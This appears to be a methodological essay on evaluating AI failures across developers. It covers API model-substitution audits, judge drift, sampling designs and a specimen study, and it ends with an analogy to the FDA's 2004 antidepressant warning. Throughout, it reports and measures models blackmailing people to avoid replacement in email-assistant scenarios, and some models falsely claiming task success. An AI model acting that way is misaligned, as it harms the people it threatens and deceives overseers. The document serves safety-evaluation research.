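Suppose two answers from A match in 12 positions on average, two answers from B match in 14, and an answer from A and one from B match in 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. To see whether 6 is large, the researcher pools the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If A and B are the same model, the labels are arbitrary, and shuffles should often produce a distance of at least 6. If only four shuffles in 1,000 do, the two original sets probably came from different models or different settings.

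In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, where an endpoint is one of four Llama models served by one of nine hosts. They accepted both full and 16-bit precision as faithful to Meta's published weights, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues disclose that coauthor Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

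A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected a known alteration 77% of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%. According to the paper, honest hosts can also fail the test because they use different serving software.

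Newer methods try to avoid such false accusations. *AgentProv* (2026) attributes many of them to system prompts that hosts add, so it compares which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes. It detected all 630 substitutions in its tests. This approach suits studies of agents, though researchers would still need to check that a host hadn't changed the tools. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) first measures how much answers vary across legitimate ways of serving a model, then looks for an excess of answers that are unusual even by that standard. It met its false-alarm limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints tested, and could detect another model supplying 10% of the answers from a few hundred requests.

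Researchers have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they have to compare the API's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues do this with *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more possible first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but a border input switches between the tied tokens. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie and stop the switching. The researchers find border inputs by sending many random prompts three times each and keeping those that give different answers. They tried the method on 131 endpoints, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as comparable earlier methods. Some APIs also return token probabilities, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses to detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning.

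Faults that affect only some requests need more checks. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests:

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here *ε* is the share of requests that reach the wrong model, *q* is the chance that such a request returns a noticeably wrong answer, and *δ* is the acceptable risk of missing the problem. With *q* at 50% and *δ* at 5%, an auditor would need about 37 requests to notice a fault affecting 16% of requests, as Anthropic's did at its worst, but about 750 to notice one affecting 0.8%, as Anthropic's did at first. These estimates are optimistic because correct models sometimes give odd answers too.

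None of these tests measures a failure rate. An update could break a tie between two tokens without changing the blackmail rate. An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun part of a study rather than discard it. Researchers may also need the developer's permission, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

### The wrong Gemini

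Gringras excluded 2,000 sycophancy answers that were labelled Gemini 3 Pro but had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which shows how easily a wrong model can get into a careful comparison. Gringras also removed 66 answers from GPT-5.2 because the stored prompt belonged to a different question.

If the 2,000 answers had stayed in the data, Google's entire sycophancy score would have described an older model. Researchers can't tell from a sycophancy score which Gemini model produced it, so they should save the model name that the API returns with each answer, if it returns one, and automatically compare it with the name they requested. This catches honest mix-ups, but not a host that reports a false name.

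Gringras also reached Gemini through three services: two run by Google, and OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models. On the multiple-choice questions, 3.0% of the answers from OpenRouter were unreadable, compared with 0.6% from each Google service. Calls through OpenRouter had a fairly short output limit, which may explain some of the difference. If a study counts unreadable answers as failures, as Gringras's main analysis did, a company's score can depend partly on which service the study used.

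### GPT-4.1 at 80% and at 91%

GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80 of 100 runs in Anthropic's 2025 study and in 91 of 100 in the 2026 rerun. If the true rate was the same both times, the best estimate of it is 85.5%, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.855 × 0.145 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.050

The 11-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That is suggestive, but the rerun included at least three models from the 2025 study, and the chance that at least one of three would show a gap this unlikely is about 8%. The gap is not enough to conclude that OpenAI had changed the model.

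Even if the gap is real, the two sets of runs differed in more than their dates. Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the first set and GPT-4o judged the second. The rerun also went through OpenRouter and used an adapted version of Anthropic's code. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose too, from 96% to 99%. A judge that flags more transcripts would raise both models' rates, whereas an update at OpenAI would affect only GPT-4.1. But a three-point rise could easily be chance, and a rate of 96% has little room to increase.

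Rescoring the original transcripts with GPT-4o could narrow this down. If GPT-4o also flagged about 91 of the 100 runs from 2025, the choice of judge would account for the gap. If it flagged about 80, researchers could run the same dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's own API and through OpenRouter on the same day, with the same code and judge. A difference between those two sets of runs would suggest that the host affects the results.

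### Safeguards during the study

Researchers can prevent much of this confusion by alternating between models as they run the tests. Suppose two models never fail, but halfway through the study the judge begins to flag 10% of harmless transcripts. If the researchers test all of model A first and then all of model B, they will measure a failure rate of 0% for A and 10% for B. If they alternate, they will measure about 5% for both, which is still wrong but keeps the comparison fair. The same applies to any change in the researchers' own software. Alternating can't cancel a change that affects only one company's model, but it spreads that model's runs over the whole study, so researchers can see a sudden jump in its failure rate partway through.

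A small control set, repeated every day or at the start of each batch, helps to show what changed. It should include:

- prompts on which each model fails about half the time, since a rate near 0% or 100% can hide a shift
- harmless requests that a model ought to fulfil, so that blanket refusal doesn't look like safety
- an open-weight model on the researchers' own computers, with its weights and software fixed
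- old transcripts for the judge to score again

If the fixed model's failure rate changes by more than chance would explain, the cause is probably in the judge or the test software. Rescoring old transcripts checks the judge separately. When Gringras rescored answers, 98.3% of 10,870 labels matched the earlier ones.

*RADE* (2026) suggests measuring drift as the share of fixed requests on which two versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering or refusing. This works when a model nearly always responds to a request the same way. But if a model blackmails in 30% of runs, two runs of the unchanged model will disagree 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 42% of the time. For such prompts, researchers should repeat the control many times and compare failure rates. Some disagreement is normal even at low randomness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes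 that Chen and colleagues found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when they asked the same version again.

Researchers should also use dated snapshots wherever a company offers them, store every full output, and record the precision of open models. Replicate, another host, identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, so a researcher can later confirm that the deployment hasn't changed. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other hosts or developers they examined.

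The conclusion also needs an expiry date. A claim that a failure exists in a dated snapshot stays true after the company withdraws the snapshot, but a claim about how common the failure is among the models people currently use goes out of date as those models change. At DeepSeek's past rate of releases, a result for "deepseek-chat" would need rechecking after about two months. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies re-evaluate or disclose when a model's abilities shift, when its answers to fixed prompts drift, or when they change a component such as the system prompt. Outsiders can't see most component changes, so they should also set a date for rerunning the control set. They may have to rerun it sooner if a snapshot is about to be withdrawn, although another host sometimes keeps the snapshot longer. Amazon, for example, listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it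 from its own API.

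## How many developers, models and scenarios to test

Researchers have to decide how many models to test, in how many scenarios, and how many times to run each scenario on each model. Extra runs are the easiest to add but usually the least useful.

### Four samples in one study

A study that runs one model 100 times in one scenario doesn't support conclusions about AI assistants in general, because it samples only one model and one scenario. Biologists face the same two problems when they play recorded calls to monkeys. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to such experiments, warns that 20 trials with one animal are still a sample of one, and that playing two recordings to 40 animals supports conclusions only about those two recordings.

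A cross-developer study takes four samples, and a large sample of one kind can't make up for a small sample of another. It samples runs from what one model would do in one scenario, scenarios from the situations in which the failure could occur, models from those each company makes, and developers from the industry.

Psychologists have known for decades that results from a few stimuli may not generalize to others, but they often ignore this. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, imagine a brain region that responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". Three words of each kind are too few to show that the region responds more to nouns than to verbs, because the responses could differ for many other reasons. In simulations with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, allowing for differences between stimuli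 reduced the apparent strength of the evidence by 67 to 81% on average. Anthropic's blackmail study also had fewer stimuli than subjects, with two main stories and 16 models.

A large number of answers can amount to a very small sample. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one set of 5,200 judged answers came from only eight distinct prompts, so the paper counts prompts rather than answers. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, builds about 45 questions from each rule. Each model's results on questions from the same rule were so alike that 40 questions carried about as much information as one independent question. In rule-by-rule comparisons, none of the four closest pairs of leading models differed significantly.

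### The error in an industry average

Suppose researchers want the average failure rate across the industry's models and a defined population of scenarios. They test *M* models on the same *S* scenarios, with *R* runs for each pair. If the models and scenarios are random draws, the variance of their estimate (the square of its standard error) is

V(model)/M + V(scenario)/S + V(model × scenario)/(M × S) + V(run)/(M × S × R)

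*V(model)* and the interaction, *V(model × scenario)*, mean the same as in Gringras's formula, with scenarios in place of benchmarks. *V(scenario)* measures how much models' overall failure rate varies between scenarios, and *V(run)* is chance variation between runs.

Take standard deviations of 0.20 for models, 0.20 for scenarios and 0.15 for the interaction, and a run variance of 0.16, which is what a 20% failure rate gives. With 16 models, one scenario and 100 runs each, the variance is

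0.04/16 + 0.04/1 + 0.0225/16 + 0.16/1,600 ≈ 0.044

and the standard error is its square root, 0.21. The table shows other ways to spend the same 1,600 runs.

| Models | Scenarios | Runs per pair | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 1 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 20 | 10 | 0.085 |
| 16 | 20 | 5 | 0.068 |
| 16 | 100 | 1 | 0.055 |

With 16 models and one scenario, a measured average failure rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 71%. The choice of scenario accounts for 91% of the variance in that average, and a million more runs would leave the standard error at 21 percentage points. With eight models and 20 scenarios, the range narrows to between 13% and 47%.

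Real failure rates may vary more across models than the figures above imply. The 16 models' blackmail rates in Anthropic's main condition had a standard deviation of 0.34, whereas the figures above imply 0.25 within one scenario. The run variance is also slightly too high, since it can't exceed 0.15 when failure rates are this spread out, but the last term is too small for that to matter. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends running a small pilot to estimate the variances, then calculating the error of each affordable design. A pilot on four models gives only a very rough estimate of *V(model)*, so researchers should also try a larger value.

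Messing's examples confirm that repetition adds little precision. On a safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Repetition matters more when the aim is to measure one model on one prompt. Even then, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found diminishing returns after about 20 to 50 runs.

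Researchers who only want to rank models may need fewer scenarios, because a hard scenario raises every model's failure rate. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a mathematics benchmark built from 100 question templates, ten templates nearly reproduced the full ranking, with a correlation of 0.96. But even with all 100 templates, one model's accuracy in one language had a standard error of 2.3 points, and halving that would take about 400 templates. Ten scenarios would probably not be enough to rank models on blackmail and related failures, since the rerun's rankings changed so much between stories.

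The formula also leaves out the judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that if a single judge is harsher on some models than on others, adding test items doesn't reduce the resulting error, because the same judge scores every item. This put a ceiling on the generalizability coefficient, which Gringras also used. On one popular benchmark, the ceiling was 0.60 for a mixed panel of nine judges and 0.80 for only the six current ones. Asking judges to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one raised the ceiling to 0.99. A blackmail study usually needs a yes-or-no verdict on each run, so its researchers would have to use several judges or correct one judge against human labels.

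### Why sixteen models are fewer than sixteen

The formula treats every model as a separate draw, but companies use similar training text and methods. Some also train a model on another model's answers (*distillation*), and some start from weights that another company published.

Different models often make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between models' forecasting errors and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Using models from different companies may reduce this similarity only slightly. In a comparison of 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points, while a typical increase in the accuracy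 of either model raised it by more than 5.

Statisticians express the loss as an *effective number*, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision. For *n* models with an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

n / ( 1 + (n − 1) × ρ )

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to models acting as judges. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were correlated at 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. Correlation also limits how much adding models helps. If every pair is correlated at 0.6, even a thousand models count as fewer than 1.7 independent judges.

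For a cross-developer study, it is more realistic to assume that models are grouped by company. Suppose 16 models come from four companies, four from each, with a correlation of 0.6 between models from the same company and none between models from different companies. Each company's four models count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.6) ≈ 1.43 independent models, so the 16 count as about 5.7. Dividing *V(model)* by 5.7 instead of 16 raises the standard error from 0.068 to 0.096 in the design with 16 models and 20 scenarios. If models from different companies also had a correlation of 0.2, the 16 would count as about 3.1.

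The correction depends on how much more alike two models' overall failure rates are when the models come from the same company. It would therefore be wrong to take the 0.6 directly from studies of shared errors, which mostly measure whether two models go wrong on the same questions. Part of that similarity comes from the questions, and the variance formula already counts such effects under *V(scenario)*. For example, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' numerical estimates, and lists awkward questions and mistakes in the answer key among the possible causes.

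Blackmail rates for the 16 models of 2025 had a correlation of about 0.3 within companies, though this estimate is very uncertain because four of the seven companies contributed only one model each. Among the newest models in the rerun, the correlation would be close to 1, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's models all had rates of 0 or 1% and DeepSeek's all had rates above 90%. At a correlation of 1, 16 models from four companies are only as informative as four independent models.

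### When every result is the same

Some results are simple enough for exact bounds. After *n* runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model shows no failures in 20 runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%. The bound falls to 3% for 100 runs and 1% for 300. The Wilson interval gives slightly higher limits because it also allows for error in the other direction. If all 20 runs use the same scenario, the bound applies only to that scenario. If each of the 20 runs uses a new scenario drawn at random from a defined population, the bound applies to the model's average failure rate over that population.

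The same reasoning applies to developers. If five developers, drawn at random from a large number, all have a model that shows the failure, the 95% lower bound on the share of developers affected is 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%. With 14 developers it is about 81%, and reaching 90% requires 29. A single exception among the five lowers the bound from 55% to about 34%.

These bounds are valid only if the developers are independent, so fourteen models from five developers support the 55% bound, not the 81% bound. The developers must also be chosen at random, but researchers nearly always choose the best-known companies or the ones whose models they can access.

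### Testing every frontier developer

There may not be 29 developers to draw from. Suppose eight companies make all the leading models, and researchers test five at random and find the failure in each. If only five of the eight were affected, the chance of drawing exactly those five would be 1 in 56, or about 2%. If six were affected, the chance of drawing five affected ones would be about 11%. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that at least six of the eight are affected. Testing the other three would probably be inexpensive, and would give the exact number of companies whose models have shown the failure.

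Testing every model of interest also improves the estimated average, because the *V(model)/M* term disappears when researchers care only about the models they tested. For eight models on 20 scenarios, the standard error falls from 0.085 to 0.047. It barely falls in the design with one scenario, because the uncertainty about other scenarios remains. Messing similarly treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately and don't want to generalise to a wider population of models.

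No sampling formula covers future models, because nobody can draw at random from models that don't exist yet, and the companies building them may read the study and change their training. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist in which expecting to see a behaviour again later goes beyond an existence claim.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a score based on early warning signs in a model's behaviour and compares it with failure rates in separate, longer scenarios. Within four kinds of risk, the correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.64, so the score explained roughly a quarter to two fifths of the variation. These correlations are strong enough to help researchers decide what to test first, but not to justify skipping the test. They also come from models that already existed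 and may not hold for new ones. In the blackmail rerun, some companies' newer models did not follow the earlier pattern.

### Choosing the models

Researchers should test one model from every developer before adding a second from any of them. Adding a second model lets them see how much one company's models differ. It should differ from the first in a way that could affect the results, such as size, generation, use of reasoning or whether its weights are public.

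*SayDo*, the robot-control study, tested six models on tasks with a hidden hazard, first in chat and then in control of a simulated robot arm. The unsafe-action rate rose by 65 percentage points for the three open-weight models but did not measurably change for the three closed ones. Testing only one of these groups would have either missed the increase or made it look universal.

The study can't determine whether open weights explain the difference, because the open and closed models came from different developers. The open ones came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so training methods or ability could explain the difference equally well. In a study of office assistants, researchers could separate some of these explanations by including open models from companies that also sell closed ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma.

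Researchers should also check whether the models share an ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared published weights and found that Llama-2-70b and a leaked Mistral model were not independent. Researchers without the weights can compare the models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Answers alone can't prove that models are related or show which came first, but a study should count such a pair as one model until someone explains the match.

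Making the set of models more independent doesn't always improve a study. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. In a failure study, adding small models might make the average more precise but less representative of the models companies would use as office assistants.

### Choosing the scenarios

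Researchers who make a prevalence claim need to define in writing the scenarios it covers. "Situations in which an AI might blackmail someone" is too vague to sample from. They could list the features that matter, such as what the model reads, what it stands to lose and whether it has an honest alternative, and commission a scenario for each combination. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) applies the psychologists' argument about stimuli to studies of language models, and adds that contamination can undermine it. The scenarios should therefore stay unpublished until testing ends.

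Some of the scenario writers should work without having seen the original scenario or any model's responses to it. A single writer's stories may share a quirk that pushes models towards the failure, and new versions of one story don't remove it. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests models on aircraft emergencies, the reasons for breaking procedure shared by at least three of four models were concentrated in four scenario templates. Models that did better overall improved much less on tasks from those templates than on the rest. If the researchers had used only those four templates, they could have mistaken a problem with particular situations for a general weakness of the technology.

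Each scenario also needs a harmless control version. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks with several hazards and on matching tasks with none. The models falsely claimed success in 61% of runs with hazards and 27% of runs without them, so the hazards explain only about 34 percentage points. *SayDo* used controls such as replacing a dangerous knife with a wooden spoon, and found that some of the safest models were overcautious. Most of its tasks also had a version with a safe way to do the job, which tests whether a model looks for one.

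The number of scenarios limits what even the simplest statistical test can show. In *SayDo*, the unsafe rate rose from chat to robot control in all eleven tasks. If each task were equally likely to go either way, the probability that all eleven would agree is 2/2¹¹, or about 1 in 1,000. With five tasks, all would agree by chance about 6% of the time, so no result could reach the usual 5% threshold. This test needs at least six tasks, and with only six, all of them must agree.

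### Comparing many models at once

Every extra model adds comparisons that could look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared each pair without correcting for multiple comparisons. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ. He recommends testing first whether the models differ at all, then comparing pairs with a stricter threshold. Among the 15 pairs formed by six real models, this kind of correction reduced the number of significant differences from five to three.

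Because every model faced the same scenarios, the comparison should also pair their scores by scenario. Miller advises subtracting one model's score from another's on each question before averaging, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing can reduce the variance of the estimated difference by up to half when there is no other noise. Researchers then need to group related questions when calculating the standard error, because Miller found that ignoring these groups could make it three times too small.

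*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, points out a problem with generalizing from a panel of 11 to 20 models. The panel is small for standard methods of handling grouped data, so tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8 to 12% of the time. Mandujano Reyes avoids this by treating models as fixed, as Messing does. That suits a study that compares twelve named models, but a study that uses them to draw conclusions about the industry has a sample of twelve at most.

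*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompts, and registering in advance which tests the correction for multiple comparisons will cover. NIST and Messing favour statistical models that estimate the variation between test items separately from the variation between runs. This is sensible for blackmail studies too, because a 30% rate could mean that a model makes threats in 30% of its runs in every scenario, or in every run of three scenarios out of ten, and a company would respond to these very differently.

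### A specimen design for the 30-in-100 failure

The study tests models from the company whose email assistant made threats in 30 of 100 runs and from all five of its rivals. It uses dated snapshots of two models from each company, the newest one sold for office work and one that differs from it in size, generation or use of reasoning.

The population is office scenarios in which a model reads company email and finds information that could damage someone whose decision affects the model. The damaging information is an affair, expense fraud, an illness or a secret job search. The model faces replacement, a conflict with its assigned goal, or both, and it may or may not have an honest way to object. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. Eight writers who haven't seen the original story write two scenarios for each combination, one for the first batch and one for a reserve. They may fix confusing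 details but may not revise a scenario to produce more threats.

| Part of the study | First batch | With the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 12 models, each scenario, 10 runs | 2,880 | 5,760 |
| 12 models, harmless version of each scenario, 5 runs | 1,440 | 2,880 |
| 12 models, original scenario, 100 runs | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Older model known to blackmail, each scenario, 5 runs | 120 | 240 |
| **Total runs** | **5,640** | **10,080** |

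The full study would cost about $630 at the rerun's price of roughly six cents a run. Long agent sessions would cost more. The study would also take the authors' and readers' time.

The rivals can see directly from the 100 runs of the original scenario whether their models behave the same way. These runs also provide a check on the set-up. If the first company's model now makes threats in fewer than about 17 or more than about 43 of the 100 runs, the change is probably not due to chance alone. The researchers alternate between models, repeat a small set of drift controls, and confirm that repeated requests produce new answers. Anand found that a request-forwarding service had returned stored copies of earlier answers for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the models look perfectly consistent.

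Two judges from different companies score each run. People who don't know which model produced the run then check every apparent threat and a random sample of the other runs. For each developer, the researchers subtract the control rate from the failure rate in each scenario and average the differences. They calculate the error from the variation between scenarios and correct for the 15 comparisons between developers. The result is an average over the 24 combinations, so estimating how often threats occur in real offices would require knowing how common each combination is.

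The study also includes a registered prediction about the six companies' next models, for instance that at least four will make threats in 10% or more of runs. Another 12 scenarios stay sealed until that test.

Researchers who check their results after every run and stop when a difference looks significant will produce false alarms. *Confidence sequences*, intervals that remain valid whenever someone stops, avoid this but are wider. With the formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), 100 runs give a margin of about 17 points, compared with 9 for the ordinary interval around a 30% rate. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, instead stops when the interval is narrow enough, and becomes more cautious when the measured rate is below 1%. The specimen design adapts that idea but adds scenarios rather than runs, and checks only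 once along the way:

1. Complete the whole first batch, whatever the early results look like.
2. Calculate a 97.5% interval for each developer's average. The stricter level allows for having two chances to stop.
3. Stop if every interval is within 10 points either side of its estimate and every developer's failure rate is at least 1%. Otherwise, run the whole reserve on all 12 models and then stop.
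4. If a model has still made no confirmed threat, try 20 new wordings on it with 20 runs each. Stop at the first confirmed threat or after all 400 runs.

With the variances assumed earlier, the intervals would be about ±12 points after the first batch and ±8 after the reserve, so the researchers should budget for both. The last step is only for the existence claim, and the researchers leave its results out of the averages. If none of the 400 runs contains a threat, they report that result and add that the model could still make threats in up to 14% of runs under any single wording they tried.

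## When evidence justifies warning a whole industry: the 2004 antidepressant warning and AI

A study like the specimen design would produce results for six companies, and the researchers would have to decide whom to tell. Drug regulators face a similar decision when a side effect appears in one product and may affect the whole class. In October 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the makers of every antidepressant to add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents.

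### The evidence behind the boxed warning

The concern began with one drug, paroxetine. In June 2003, the FDA advised against using it for depression in under-18s, after its maker's trials suggested a raised risk of suicidality. The agency then collected data on other antidepressants. In *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs*, Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin (2006), who worked at the FDA, pooled 24 trials of nine drugs, in which 4,582 young patients were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo. Companies had sponsored 23 of the trials and left some unpublished, but the FDA had the data.

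The companies had also described possible suicidal events in different ways, so the FDA had Columbia University organise an independent review. Nine outside experts classified 427 events (Posner and colleagues, 2007). Three experts judged each event without knowing which treatment the patient had received. The experts added 26 possibly suicidal events that the companies had missed and removed 12 that the companies had counted.

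About 4% of patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The pooled risk was 1.95 times as high on a drug as on placebo, with a 95% interval from 1.28 to 2.98. Only one of the 24 trials had a statistically significant result by itself, with an interval from 1.02 to 20.92. Four trials recorded no suicidal thoughts or behaviour in either group.

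Most of the trials were too small to settle the question. They averaged 191 patients, so with an even split, rates of 4% and 2% would mean about four cases on the drug and two on placebo. The standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 percentage points, larger than the difference. Pooling the trials reduces it to about 0.5 points. Someone who read the trials one at a time would have seen 23 inconclusive results and might have decided the drugs were safe.

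The FDA applied the warning to all antidepressants, including some that no company had tested in children. For those drugs, it relied on a prediction from the drugs that had been tested. Its outside advisers had voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning.

Later trials in adults showed that the risk of suicidal thoughts or behavior depended on age. For every 1,000 patients treated, the drugs were associated with 14 more cases among people under 18 and 5 more among those aged 18 to 24, but 1 fewer among those aged 25 to 64 and 6 fewer among those 65 and older. The FDA extended the warning to young adults in 2007. A notice to AI developers might similarly need to go to every company but cover only some uses.

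### Whether the warning did harm

Untreated depression can also lead to suicide, so a warning that frightened families away from treatment could lead to deaths even though the risk was real. Lu and colleagues studied the records of 11 US health plans in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (2014). In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below its earlier trend, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs were about 22% above theirs. Suicide deaths did not change measurably.

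The weakest part of Lu and colleagues' argument is their use of the poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts, because the records include accidents and leave out attempts by other means. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) defend the warning in *Duty to Warn* and argue that such studies don't show that it increased suicide. Soumerai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a 2024 systematic review. The fall in treatment is well supported, but its effect on suicide is much harder to establish because the warning and the press coverage reached the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

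### What carries over to AI testing

AI researchers can also pool their studies. A serious failure that occurs in 2% of runs may look like chance in each of ten small studies but be unmistakable when they are combined. The studies have to count the same thing, however, and AI teams often don't. For example, one team may count pressure through a third party as blackmail while another does not. The Columbia method would work well here. Several people would apply one written definition to every team's transcripts without knowing which company's model produced them.

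The placebo group also has an equivalent, the harmless control version of a scenario. Researchers can run the same model in both versions, whereas a patient takes either the drug or the placebo.

The FDA's trials enrolled real patients and randomly assigned who took the drug. AI researchers can randomise the wording of a prompt, but they usually write the test situations themselves, and nobody randomly assigns training methods to companies. A difference between two companies' models could therefore come from any of the many ways the companies differ.

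Paroxetine was the same molecule in 2006 as in 2003, so old trials still applied to it. An AI developer may have replaced its model before researchers finish pooling the results. The FDA could also require a new label, while an independent group that tests AI models usually cannot compel a company to hand over unpublished results or act on a warning.

### A rule for when to warn

Let *p* be the probability that a failure is general, *C* the cost of warning the industry when it isn't, and *L* the cost of staying silent when it is. A warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and silence has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. The warning is cheaper when

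p > C / (C + L)

If a missed warning is nine times as harmful as a false one, then *C* = 1, *L* = 9 and the threshold is 1/10. The industry should receive a warning once the failure is more than 10% likely to be general, even though most warnings near that threshold would be false.

The threshold depends on what companies are asked to do. Running a check might take each company an afternoon, so let *C* be 0.1. Suppose the check finds a general failure 80% of the time and the company then fixes it. The request prevents 80% of *L*, or 7.2, so the threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + 7.2), or about 1.4%. A demand to change products could take a useful feature away from millions of people, so let *C* be 5. *L* is still 9, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 9), or about 36%. It is higher mainly because a mistaken demand does 50 times as much harm as a mistaken request.

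The earlier invented record of single-model reports shows how evidence changes *p*. About 23% of those reports described general failures, which is enough to justify a request or a warning but not a demand. When a second company's model also failed on one fixed prompt, the share rose to 83%. If the second model passed, the share would fall to about 6% (3.2 general failures out of 54.5 unconfirmed reports), which is too low for a warning but still enough to justify asking other companies to run the check.

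The antidepressant dispute shows a gap in the rule, which assumes that a correct warning does no harm. If a warning does harm *C* whether or not the failure is general, the threshold becomes *C*/*L*. The threshold for the ordinary warning then rises only from 10% to 11%, but the threshold for the demand rises from 36% to 56%.

### Warning early or waiting for prevalence

People who think an existence claim is enough to justify a warning can point to the FDA's delay. By early 2004, an FDA reviewer, Andrew Mosholder, had pooled the trials using the companies' descriptions of events and found that the drugs roughly doubled the risk. The agency kept him from presenting that conclusion at a public hearing in February and waited for the Columbia review, which led to much the same estimate. Meanwhile, doctors kept prescribing the drugs without the boxed warning. Delay can be worse with AI, because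 a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them.

Those who would wait can reply that nobody knew in February how the review would turn out. If it had overturned Mosholder's result, an early warning would have needlessly reduced treatment. The harm from false alarms also accumulates, because a company that has searched for three failures its models don't have may ignore a fourth notice even if it is correct.

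The size of that effect can determine whether a warning is justified. Of the 70 single-model reports discussed earlier, 16 describe general failures. Suppose that *C* = 1, *L* = 9, and a warning prevents 90% of the loss while developers trust warnings but 30% once they have stopped trusting them.

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Say nothing | 144 |
| Warn about all 70 at once, with trust intact | 68 |
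| Warn about all 70 at once, with trust gone | 155 |
| Warn only after a fixed-prompt test on a second company's model | 43, plus any harm during the delay |
| Ask all developers to check for all 70 at once | 34 |

Once companies no longer trust warnings, warning about everything is worse than staying silent. Waiting for a second test is better than warning at once only if the test is quick. If about a quarter of the preventable harm happened during the delay, the advantage would disappear. Both sides could accept the same rule and still disagree, because one expects confirmation to be slow and harm to be fast, while the other expects companies to start ignoring warnings. The trust figures in the example are invented, and better figures would help settle the disagreement more than another principle would.

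The last row suggests that they can make an early request, which falls between a full warning and silence. A mistaken request does little harm as long as it takes little work to answer and doesn't present a suspicion as a finding.

### Four grades of notice

The FDA used several grades of warning. It gave advice about one drug in 2003, asked the makers of ten drugs in March 2004 to add stronger cautions about monitoring patients, and ordered the boxed warning in October. It never banned the drugs. AI testers could use four grades.

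| Notice | What it asks | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
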